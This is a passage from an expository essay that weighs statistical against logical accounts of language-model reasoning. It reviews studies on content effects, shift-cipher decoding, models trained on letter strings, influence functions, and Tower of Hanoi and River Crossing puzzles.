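Suppose the user adds, "This Sunday the harbour is open for a regatta." If the model now answers that the closure no longer applies, a single sentence has changed the outcome, without a series of trials. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that the change is temporary, since a new conversation starts from the same weights, so the underlying transition was never modified. The change is temporary, but their first premise doesn't say that a rational change must last. Some chatbots also save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next.

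Treating all training as conditioning raises a separate problem. A child who learns long division from exercises marked right or wrong may end up with a procedure that works for numbers she has never seen. Adjusting a language model's weights could likewise strengthen a link between two words, or build something closer to the general procedure in Levesque's pamphlet.

A model's ability to respond to new information in a prompt doesn't show that it infers. The model might change its answer about the ferry only because the words "open" and "regatta" make cheerful continuations more likely. The argument from frozen weights still fails to establish that models merely associate.

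### Rothschild on domain-general inference

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, starts from what models can do and sets a deliberately modest standard. He counts a system as succeeding at domain-general inference if it does more than recall memorised text and regularly makes reasonably good inferences across many of the subjects people reason about, such as causes, places, numbers and other people's goals. In one of his examples, an unopened roll of toilet paper sits on a table with one leg an inch too short. GPT-4o answered that the table would tilt and gravity would move the roll towards the lower side.

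Rothschild rejects the claim that models copy their answers, because no training text could contain most questions together with their answers. The estimate for word problems also suggested this. Even a model that answered with a stored passage would have to make a difficult inference to choose the right one. He grants that models have trouble with logic, mathematics and long arguments, but he was writing about the models of 2024, and the best models are no longer generally weak at mathematics.

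Rothschild thinks language leaves out nearly everything except what people care about. Thirty seconds of poor-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, while the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A system that predicts text therefore has far fewer possibilities to consider than one that predicts video, and he thinks this is why AI systems trained extensively on language reason across many subjects and others do not.

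Gottlieb and colleagues raise a general objection to arguments from ability. Seeing requires inference, because the eye's data are compatible with many different scenes, but the visual system makes that inference, not the person. A model's abilities might likewise depend on inferences that some part of it makes and that we shouldn't credit to the model. This objection matters if the question is whether the model is a thinker, but it matters little to the logical account, which a process in one part of the network would satisfy.

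More importantly, Rothschild's standard is too low to decide between the two accounts. A hybrid of stored patterns and rules of thumb, like the one Block considered, could give reasonable answers on many subjects. It would have predicted that the toilet roll moves downhill, because things on slopes usually do. Ruling out such a system requires problems where logical form and resemblance to stored patterns lead to different answers.

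## What the statistical and logical accounts predict

Problems of this kind can help settle the dispute only if defenders of each account say beforehand which results would count against it.

### An account that fits every result

Shanahan holds the weak statistical account, that a model's outputs are samples from a learned distribution over text. Few people on either side reject it, because it describes how engineers build and run the models.

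No experiment can count against the weak account, however. Suppose researchers give a model 1,000 arguments in invented words. Its distribution gives valid conclusions a high probability if it gets them all right and a low one if it gets them all wrong. A distribution can assign any probabilities to the possible continuations as long as they add up to one, so every possible set of answers fits some distribution. Neither a model's failure on a logic test nor its success on a hard proof is therefore evidence for or against the weak account.

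### Imitation and approximate retrieval

The strong statistical account, that a model succeeds only so far as a problem and its solution resemble the training text, could turn out to be false. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, give it a mathematical form. They hypothesise that the success of a chain of thought depends on how far the test problems depart from the training distribution, and not on the model's design or size. They measure the gap by the total variation distance, Δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have nothing in common. They then prove that, with high probability,

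expected test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

where B is the largest possible error on one problem.

This theorem gives an upper bound on the error but no lower bound. Once Δ reaches one half, the upper bound is at least B, which the error can never exceed anyway. The theorem is therefore compatible with both total failure and a perfect score on an entirely new kind of problem. The strong account also depends on the claim that the actual error grows with the distance, which only experiments can support.

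*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (Shao and Cheng, 2025) describes a chain of thought as constrained imitation. In their view, an instruction to think step by step restricts the model to texts that look like worked solutions. Such texts tend to end in correct answers, so the model's often do too. True reasoning, as they define it, would require the model to combine known rules in new ways, handle abstract symbols, grasp causes, stay consistent and apply principles to problems with an unfamiliar structure. But deduction doesn't require grasping causes. Someone told that all squirgles are splonky and that Gilfred is a squirgle can conclude that Gilfred is splonky without knowing what makes squirgles splonky.

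Shao and Cheng report no experiments, but their view has testable consequences. A model that only imitates reasoning should do badly on problems with a new structure, be sensitive to rephrasing, and produce plausible nonsense where a reasoner would make an identifiable logical mistake. They also expect a model that can add three-digit numbers to fail in a radically different notation, because it could not work out the rules. That test is informative only if the prompt explains the notation, since people can't add in an unknown notation either.

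The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati prefers the term "approximate retrieval". *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) argues that a language model rebuilds a likely completion word by word, mixing pieces of different texts, whereas a database returns exactly what was stored in it. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that a model can interpolate an answer from similar questions without having seen the exact one. Testing a model on a new question is therefore not enough to refute approximate retrieval. Researchers also need to remove or disguise the question's resemblance to familiar ones.

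Kambhampati has since moderated his view slightly. In a 2026 interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he placed reasoning models between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compared their written steps to words that people mumble to jog their memory, where the choice of words hardly matters. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) ask whether the steps lead to the solution "in some logical way" or merely change the probabilities of the next token. Written steps change those probabilities on any account, so the disagreement is about why the change favours the right answer.

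### Who holds the logical account

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) defend a version of the logical account, which holds that a model can follow the form of an argument whatever its content. They studied how Meta's Llama3-70B continues simple patterns of arbitrary tokens. They propose that the network replaces the tokens with something like variables, predicts the next variable, and then looks up its token. In their view, reasoning in such models depends on such mechanisms rather than on "less abstract forms of statistical approximation".

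Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that a model that had solved a well-known open problem in mathematics "is reasoning like a human would", and he stressed that it had not used a proof checker. His claim differs from the logical account, because human reasoning also depends on content. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) concludes that people rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning about causes. A model that reasoned exactly as people do might therefore fail a strict test of the logical account.

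A middle position is that models learn procedures from their training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) presents evidence that models reason by drawing on documents that show how to carry out a procedure, and that they depend less on individual documents when reasoning than when recalling facts. This counts against plain retrieval of answers, but it does not settle whether the learned procedures work for any content or only for content like that in the documents. A single model may also both memorise and reason. Mitchell's earlier essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?* cites researchers who think the two can "co-exist in a continuum".

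Both sides can agree that long problems are harder than short ones. They disagree about what happens when length and logical form stay the same and only the resemblance to the training text changes. The strong statistical account predicts that accuracy falls as the resemblance decreases, while the logical account predicts that it stays level, apart from occasional slips.

### Two measures of logical consistency

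Højer proposes two numbers that could make this disagreement measurable. The first, ε (epsilon), limits how far the model's output distribution may move when someone rewrites a problem without changing its logic. If x is the original problem and x′ the rewritten one, then

½ Σ |P(a | x) − P(a | x′)| ≤ ε

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens a. The left side is the total variation distance again, written in a form that is easier to calculate. The second number, δ (delta), limits how far the probability of a valid conclusion y may fall short of 1:

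P(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

Both conditions must hold for every problem and every rewriting in the set, so the worst case fixes ε and δ.

For example, take the problem "If it is raining, the street is wet. It is raining. Is the street wet?" and the same problem in invented words, "If the mivvet is brenal, the tolk is sard. The mivvet is brenal. Is the tolk sard?" Suppose the model gives almost all its probability to three answers. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

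| Next token | Familiar words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| "No" | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| "Unclear" | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The three differences are 0.15, 0.06 and 0.09, and ε is half their sum, 0.15. The probability of the valid answer is 0.04 below 1 in familiar words and 0.19 below 1 in invented ones, so δ for the pair is 0.19.

A test that counted only correct answers under greedy decoding would miss this difference, because the model would answer "yes" both times. The difference could still matter in a long argument. If a program sampled ten such steps independently, all ten would be right 66% of the time with familiar words and 12% with invented ones.

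The correct answer must be the same in both versions of a problem, as "yes" is here, or researchers must translate the answers back. Otherwise, if the model had to write out its conclusion, a perfect reasoner would write "the street is wet" for one version and "the tolk is sard" for the other. The two distributions would have nothing in common, and ε would be 1. The test also needs invalid arguments, because a model that always answered "yes" would score a perfect 0 on both measures. An example is "If the mivvet is brenal, the tolk is sard. The tolk is sard. Is the mivvet brenal?", for which the right answer is "unclear".

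Even with these controls, the measures describe only outputs. A large enough version of Block's lookup table would score 0 on both, and Højer accepts that they would show only how stable a model's map from contexts to probabilities is. They are most useful for comparing trends. On the strong account, δ should rise steadily as the wording becomes less familiar, but on the logical account it should stay about the same, though never quite at zero.

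### Five interventions and their expected results

Researchers can make other changes besides rewriting a problem. The table shows what each account predicts for five changes. On the weak account, either result is possible in every row.

| Intervention | Strong statistical account | Logical account |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the content with unfamiliar or invented words | Accuracy falls as the problem looks less like the training text | Accuracy stays about the same |
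| Make the right answer an improbable string | The model often gives a more familiar wrong answer | The model still gives the right answer, with perhaps a few more slips |
| Remove a type of problem from training | The model fails on that type, even if it has learned the parts | The model solves it by combining rules it has learned |
| Corrupt a written step | The model keeps the familiar answer, or changes it in a way that does not follow from the step | The model corrects the step, or gives the answer that follows from it |
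| Alter an internal state that stands for a logical role | The effect depends on the particular words, or the answer simply gets worse | The answer changes to the one the rule gives for the new role, whatever the words |

An easy way to make the right answer improbable is to ask for the words of a sentence in reverse order. "Mat the on sat cat the" is correct, but hardly anyone would write it. For the third row, the training text must still contain the rules that the missing type of problem requires, because the logical account does not imply that a model can apply a rule it has never had a chance to learn.

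Corrupting a step separates the two accounts less well than the other interventions do, because it mainly tests whether the model uses its written steps. In the problem about Ana's pencils, a researcher could change "4 × 3 = 12" to "4 × 3 = 13" and see whether the final answer becomes 15. A model might get from 13 to 15 because "13 + 2 = 15" is a familiar sum. Or it might still give the right answer, 14, because it had already worked that out inside the network by a sound procedure.

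In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) set up an especially clear conflict between predictions, using small networks they trained themselves. Each problem shows three tokens in an ABA or ABB pattern, then two new tokens, and the network must add a third that completes the same pattern. With made-up words as tokens, if the example is "dax fep fep", the right completion of "wug zot" is "zot".

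In one version of the training data, each word appears only as an A or only as a B. A network could then use a shortcut, copying the first new word if the example ends in an A-word and the second otherwise. At test time, Li and Webb reverse the roles of the words, so the shortcut always gives the wrong answer while the rule still gives the right one. They found that a network could learn either kind of solution, depending largely on how varied its training data were. The strong account may therefore be true of some models but not others.

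### What a fair test needs

Checking how closely a problem resembles the training text requires knowing what that text contains. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* quotes researchers who consider tests of reasoning "difficult to interpret" if the tests don't account for the training data. Zhao and colleagues avoid this difficulty by training models from scratch on strings of letters.

Besides knowing the training data, researchers need to choose a measure of resemblance before the test. Otherwise, a defender of the strong account can explain any success by saying that the problem must have resembled something in the training data. Total variation distance is too crude, because it is 1 whenever the training distribution contains none of the test problems, whether those problems are near copies of training problems or completely unlike them. Zhao and colleagues therefore also need their finer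 distinctions between changes of task, length and format.

A comparison with a symbolic program can show that a rewritten problem still has the same logic. When Kambhampati disguised the names of objects and actions in planning problems, ordinary planning programs had no trouble with the changes. People are a better guide to whether the new version is harder to read, but they must work under the same conditions as the model. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a comparison in which people received instructions and practice while models received neither. They also warn against dismissing a model's method just because people use a different one, and argue that competence depends on how general the method is.

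A wrong answer can be a slip or a sign that the ability is missing. Millière and Rathkopf list three causes of failure that are compatible with having the ability:

- The task may demand something irrelevant. A model may give "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied" and still do badly when someone asks it which sentence is better.
- The model may have too little room to compute, for example if it has to answer without writing any steps.
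- Another process, such as a memorised answer, may interfere with a sound procedure.

Interference is the hardest to explain as a slip, because the strong account also predicts that familiar answers will displace right ones. A defender of the logical account needs independent evidence that the model has the sound procedure, since otherwise they could excuse any failure as a slip. Researchers might find the procedure inside the network, or show that accuracy recovers when they remove the interference.

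A correct answer can also mislead. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve visual puzzles and state the rule behind each one. They concluded that accuracy alone can overestimate a model's ability when the puzzles are given as text and underestimate it when they are given as images. Researchers should also say whether the model could call other programs, since a proof checker or a planner might have done the logical reasoning.

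Finally, a test of what models can do now has to use current models. Bubeck dismissed some well-known negative results, saying they came from a quirk in obsolete models. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed for the article accepted that failures of small open models may not carry over to the latest commercial ones.

This requirement conflicts with the need for known training data, because the leading companies keep the workings of their models secret. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also withhold the raw chains of thought, so outsiders can't corrupt a step and see what follows. Researchers can control everything in a small model they train themselves, but they can test the strongest models only from the outside. Evidence about the strongest models therefore has to come mostly from the first two rows of the table, and evidence about mechanisms mostly from weaker models.

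## Tests that change the content, the likely answer or the training data

### The same logic with different content

The easiest way to vary a problem is to keep its form and change its subject. "All birds lay eggs; all hens lay eggs; so all hens are birds" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. Replacing "hens" with "crocodiles" makes the error obvious. Someone who looked only at form would reject both arguments equally often, but people tend to accept the one with the believable conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect. In *Language Models, Like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues reported the same tendency in language models, which were more accurate when the content of a problem supported the logically correct answer.

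Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested the idea on GSM8K's word problems in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned the problems into templates and found that models did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores by as much as 65%. In one problem, the remark was that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

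More recently, Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 models the same short everyday scenes, each with a missing word and two words to choose from. In one pair of scenes, either Chicago or a painting is north of Ali. Ali turns around, and the question is where Chicago or the painting is now. The answer is still "north", because turning around moves neither. People chose correctly 64% of the time when such scenes named a distant place and 58% when they named a nearby object.

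Gemma-4-12b, a small Google model, did worse on both kinds, and it too did worse with nearby objects than with distant places. On average, its score for the wrong word exceeded its score for the right one by 2.5 with distant places and by 7.3 with nearby objects. The softmax function converts those gaps to odds of about 12 to 1 and 1,500 to 1 in favor of the wrong word over the right one.

Across all the scenes, people got 71% right and Gemma-4-12b got 61%. The kinds of scene that were hard for people were mostly hard for the model too (a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The human mistakes were not just carelessness, since a second group of 70 people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same items again, and some defended them.

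These results weaken the argument, often made by critics, that a content effect proves a model isn't reasoning, because by that standard people don't reason either. Studdiford and Lupyan's explanation is that models match patterns much as people do. That explanation fits the stronger models less well. The errors of GPT-5.2 (87% correct) and DeepSeek-R1 (90% correct) resembled people's errors less than those of some weaker models did.

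Many of the scenes also depend on factual knowledge, so they are not strictly tests of logic. In one, the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder, but both people and models often got this wrong. The right answer depends on knowing that a stove heats only what stands on it, so a model that answered wrongly might have reasoned validly from a false premise.

Conditional sentences come closer to a pure test of form, and here people depart from logic for a good reason. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages. In one item, Mary says that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50, but Paul does not mow it. Logic leaves open whether he got the money, since he could have earned it by cooking dinner, but most listeners take Mary to mean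 that he gets it only if he mows. In another item, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven, but John is not hungry. Listeners conclude that there is pizza anyway. The two sentences have the same form and the "if" part is false in both, so a reasoner that went by form alone would answer "can't tell" to both.

People drew these extra conclusions in all four languages. Some models followed the truth table of the conditional exactly and ignored what a speaker would mean. Others departed from it but still interpreted both kinds of sentence the same way. The answers of models built for reasoning were no closer to people's than those of other models. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which are not the newest but are far more capable than those in the older studies.

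The logical account predicts that a model will treat the two sentences alike, while an account based on simple imitation of ordinary speech does not. However, introductory logic textbooks include the truth table of "if", so a model might have learned to answer such questions as a textbook would. The content studies therefore leave open whether a strict logical account fits the strong models. They count against it for the small models, whose accuracy visibly depends on the subject.

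### Decoding a shift cipher

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and the reader decodes the message by moving each letter back the same number of places. With a shift of 3, FDW decodes to CAT, because F goes back to C, D to A and W to T. The procedure is the same whether the result is a common word or a meaningless string, so researchers can change how probable the right answer is without changing the logic.

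In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) sorted seven-letter strings, each two tokens long, into five groups by the probability GPT-2 gave them. The most probable group contained words such as "mariner" and "shrines", and the least probable contained strings such as "xcbrouw". They encoded every string with all 25 possible alphabet shifts and asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to recover the originals, giving one solved example and using greedy decoding.

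When GPT-4 had to answer at once, it got nothing right for most shifts. When it wrote out the letters one by one, it got 32% right on average. It was nearly perfect on a version of the task that used numbers instead of letters, where 6, 4, 23 becomes 3, 1, 20, for example. So it could subtract but often failed at the equivalent step with letters.

GPT-4's accuracy at different shifts suggests how it decoded the words. Suppose a model moves through the alphabet one letter at a time, in whichever direction is shorter, and each move goes wrong 1% of the time. A shift of 25 then takes one move forward per letter. The model would decode a seven-letter word correctly 93% of the time at a shift of 1 or 25, 43% of the time at 12, and 40% of the time at 13, the hardest shift. GPT-4's accuracy fell from shift 1 to shift 12 and rose again from 20 to 25. Some of its mistakes came from going the right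 distance in the wrong direction. Prabhakar and colleagues call this noisy reasoning, meaning a sound procedure in which any step may go wrong.

However, GPT-4's accuracy peaked at a shift of 13, where this calculation gives the lowest accuracy. Thirteen is by far the most common shift in online text, because forum users use it to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers. The peak therefore suggests memorisation.

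The probability of the answer also made a large difference. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable strings. Prabhakar and colleagues also compared the letters GPT-4 wrote in its chain of thought with its final answer. Each row of the table covers 100 words.

| Shift and type of word | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong |
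|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, probable | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, improbable | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13, probable | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, improbable | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

If the steps give S, T, A and Z, a model that favours likely text may still answer STAY. This corrects the mistake if the code stood for STAY, but produces a wrong answer if it stood for STAZ. At a shift of 4, GPT-4 recovered from wrong letters 34 times with probable words and only once with improbable ones. At a shift of 13, it recovered 19 times even with improbable strings. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could also decode this common shift directly, without relying on the steps, because it had memorised it.

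For probable words at a shift of 13, the letters GPT-4 wrote out spelled the right word only 16% of the time, yet its final answer was right 70% of the time. The letters still helped. When the researchers had GPT-4 write an asterisk in place of each letter, it did about as badly as when it answered immediately. A string with one wrong letter may be close enough for GPT-4 to work out the right word, but a row of asterisks doesn't identify any of the letters.

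GPT-4's accuracy at a shift of 13 fell from 30% with greedy decoding to 0.33% with random sampling at a temperature of 1. A system that applied the rule exactly would give the correct letter a probability of 1 at each step, so the temperature would make no difference.

Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 used a mixture of memory, guesswork and a noisy version of real reasoning. That seems right, and neither account easily explains the results. The strong statistical account does not easily explain why accuracy recovers at shifts in the twenties, which are uncommon, or how GPT-4 correctly decoded 26% of the meaningless strings. The logical account can explain a few more errors when the answer is improbable, but not a drop of 44 percentage points in accuracy.

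A defender of the logical account could reply that GPT-4 had the procedure and that familiar words interfered with it. The number version gives some independent evidence for this, but it isn't conclusive, because that version also removes the need to know the order of the alphabet. When the researchers kept the letters but listed their positions in the prompt, accuracy improved, but the peak at 13 remained.

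### Cipher tests on reasoning models

The cipher test comes from *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. They reported that GPT-4 decoded 51% of sentences when the answer was probable and 13% when it was improbable. They expected this gap because GPT-4 was trained to predict text. A model trained to solve problems might behave differently, so they repeated several of their tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

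o1 did better than earlier models on many of these tasks, but the same trend remained. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that its accuracy on the cipher ran from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The trend also appeared when o1 decoded Pig Latin, reversed lists of words and swapped articles with the words before them.

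o1 had much less trouble with rare versions of a task. It decoded text shifted by 12 letters as well as text shifted by 13 when the answer was a likely sentence, and did worse on the shift of 12 only when the answer was less likely. It made acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, but used far more tokens for the second letters. A defender of the logical account can accept the acronym result, since accuracy barely fell on the unfamiliar version.

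McCoy and colleagues suggest two explanations for the remaining trend. Likely text may be easier for the model to generate, in its chain of thought as elsewhere. Or o1 may in effect compare several chains and select one whose answer looks plausible. OpenAI does not show o1's chains of thought, so the researchers could not tell which explanation applied.

Other teams have found similar effects with other ciphers and models. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), models behaved differently at a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar supposedly used and tutorials often explain, than at shifts of 6 or 9. When GPT-4o had to answer without writing any steps at a shift of 3, it also did much better with English words than with random ones.

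*CipherBank* (2025) reports that models decoding a message often wrote a synonym of the right word. Decoding letter by letter could hardly produce a synonym, since its letters are different, so the models must have decoded part of the message and guessed the rest from its meaning. When the researchers added noise to the messages, which makes guessing harder, Claude 3.5's score fell from 59% to 25%, and the score of o1-mini, a small reasoning model, fell from 24% to 6%.

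Part of the weakness may come from not knowing what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for producing better instructions for a task. On the cipher, its instructions helped most at the uncommon shifts, possibly because they spell out this step. They also helped weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini at low effort, though GPT-4o became less accurate at a shift of 10. If explicit instructions can remove much of the gap, the models had more trouble starting the procedure reliably than following it.

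Researchers do not seem to have published cipher test results for the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether the 45-point gap that o1 showed has closed. The test would be easy to do and informative, provided the model could not run code.

### Models trained on letter strings

Zhao and colleagues trained their models on strings of letters and two operations that change them. The first replaces every letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The second moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. In the main experiments, each problem asks for two operations in a row, and the solution gives the string after the first operation and then the final answer.

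In one experiment, the models were trained on the sequences RR, RM and MR, where R is replacing and M is moving, and were then tested on MM. The training data included both operations many times, in both positions, but never M twice in a row. The models solved 100% of the problems of the kinds they had trained on, but only 0.01% of the MM problems. On the MM problems, the string after the first operation was always correct.

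Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were reproducing the closest pattern from training. The experiment's design suggests how they could have done this. In the training text, whenever M came first, R came second, so a network could learn "after M, do R" without using the second instruction. This shortcut fits every training example. On MM, it correctly turns APPLE into PPLEA, but then produces CCYRN instead of PLEAP. The opposite experiment, with RR left out, gave the same result, as we would expect if the models had learned this kind of shortcut.

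In another experiment, models trained only on RM were tested on MR. The two operations give the same result in either order, so APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways. The models always gave the right final answer but the wrong intermediate string, presumably because they still did R first.

Changes in length also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and often added or dropped letters to make four. Models trained only on problems with a certain number of operations could not handle a different number. Stray tokens also reduced accuracy, especially when the researchers inserted them among the letters or the names of the operations.

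The results for these models fit the strong statistical account well. The models solved problems that matched the training text but failed once a problem departed from it, even when they had learned all the parts. This was true of models with 62,000 parameters and of models with 3 billion.

The implications for large commercial models are less clear. Whether Li and Webb's small networks learned a shortcut or a general rule depended largely on how varied their training data were, and data with two operations and three combinations have very little variety. Such data did not push the network to read the second instruction. A commercial model has been trained on an enormous number of instructions in different orders, and a shortcut like "after M, do R" would fail on most of them.

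Zhao and colleagues tried to answer this objection by training two larger existing models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion, in a similar way, and they report the same trends. But these models had answered the letter problems at random beforehand, so they learned the two operations only from the same narrow set of examples. The result shows that a capable model can still learn a shortcut from narrow data, but not that its other abilities rest on shortcuts.

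When Zhao and colleagues added examples of the missing combination to the training data, at a rate of about 15 in 100,000, the models quickly learned to handle it. The researchers read this as a sign that models need to see similar patterns. It could equally mean that the models had already learned the two operations separately and needed only a few examples to learn that the second instruction mattered. Learning a new operation from scratch would probably have taken more examples.

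### Tracing answers back to training documents

For a model trained on ordinary text, researchers can start from an answer and estimate which training documents contributed to it. Ruis and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* using influence functions, a statistical method that estimates how the probability of an output would change if the model had trained without a certain document. They applied it to two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of five million documents from the models' training text.

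For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of the line through two points. For (1, 2) and (3, 8), the slope is (8 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 3. If the model had retrieved this answer, documents in which these points appear with the number 3 should have ranked high in influence. In the study, documents containing the answer to a reasoning question usually did not rank high. The influential documents tended to explain the method or contain code for it, and the same documents influenced many questions of the same type.

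This is evidence against simple retrieval of answers, but the models still depended on training documents about slopes. Influence functions give only approximate estimates. The five million documents sampled are also a small part of such a model's training data, so the sample may have missed documents that contained the answers.

Zhao's results and Ruis's are compatible. The training data for the letter-string models included no text explaining the operations and very few combinations of them. The training data for the models that Ruis and colleagues studied included many explanations of slopes, in words and in code, with many different numbers. If the variety of the training data makes the difference, as in Li and Webb's experiment, both accounts can be true of the same model for different subjects.

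### Puzzles that get longer

Puzzles let researchers make a problem longer without adding rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg to hold discs temporarily and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

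In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models this puzzle and three others, with 25 attempts at each size. Where they could, they compared two versions of a model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a long chain of thought. The versions without a long chain of thought did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, while the reasoning versions did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size, both versions scored close to zero.

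Shojaee and colleagues call this collapse. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. The models also failed at about the same size when the prompt gave them the solution method and they only had to carry it out.

A decline in accuracy with length does not by itself favour either account, but a constant error rate would not produce a collapse like this one. Suppose Claude solved five-disc puzzles 94% of the time, which implies an error rate of 0.2% per move. At that rate, it would solve eight-disc puzzles 60% of the time, but almost none of the solutions it tried in its chain of thought for eight or more discs were correct. Claude also made its first mistake earlier in some larger puzzles, after more than 100 moves with ten discs but before the 50th move with twelve.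 Someone applying a fixed procedure should make the first mistake at about the same point in both.

Comparing different puzzles comes closer to testing the strong account. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 moves. Claude failed, going only about four moves before making an illegal one, although it could complete the 31 moves of five-disc Hanoi almost perfectly. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. The strong account would predict this result, but the two puzzles also differ in other ways, and the researchers say they chose the sizes to compare results within each puzzle, not between puzzles.

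### The reply from Lawsen

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which was written by the AI model Claude Opus. The paper contains three objections.

The first objection is that models could not fit long solutions into their output. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for twelve discs but not thirteen. This does not explain the collapse, because eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before reaching their limits, and argues that they chose to stop. In one transcript, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain unfinished lists of moves, but not illegal moves in the middle of a list.

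The second objection is correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, and Shojaee and colleagues counted these cases as failures. A revised version of their paper uses fewer than six pairs. The mistake does not affect the failure with three pairs, because that puzzle has a solution.

Lawsen's third objection is that listing moves tests stamina more than reasoning. When asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable percentages, but the result is plausible. However, it is weak evidence of reasoning, because writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and many websites print the answer. Under the strong account, models should succeed on this kind of problem. A better test would have been to ask for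 a program that solves a puzzle nobody had written about.

*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, concedes that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. Sceptics reply that people built computers for this very reason, and that a machine ought to do better. That is a fair complaint about a product, but it has no bearing on whether a system reasons, unless people who lose their place in a long list of moves are not reasoning either.

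### Retests of the puzzle results

Later experiments have separated some of these causes. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing tests. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models still went wrong at around eight discs even when they could work through the solution in stages, so the limit on output was not the only cause. On River Crossing, they did very well once the researchers removed the impossible cases, and they solved some cases with more than 100 pairs.

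In a transcript from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model working without a long chain of thought, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle. On move 23 it put disc 5 on top of disc 3, which is smaller. It continued to make illegal moves and wrote after move 63 that all the discs had reached the target peg. The shortest solution takes 127 moves for seven discs and 63 for six. The model apparently kept following the pattern of a solution after it had stopped tracking where the discs were.

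If losing track is the main problem, shorter and more separate steps should help. *LEAD* (2026) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, another of the four puzzles. Accuracy still fell over long runs of easy steps. Giving the model each step as a separate task helped more than only shortening the text it had to read. Creswell and colleagues had used the same remedy in Selection-Inference. Sinha and colleagues likewise attribute failures on long, simple tasks to mistakes in carrying out a plan, not to an inability to reason. The distinction is useful, but it only partly defends the logical account, because that account also says that models can carry out a procedure correctly.

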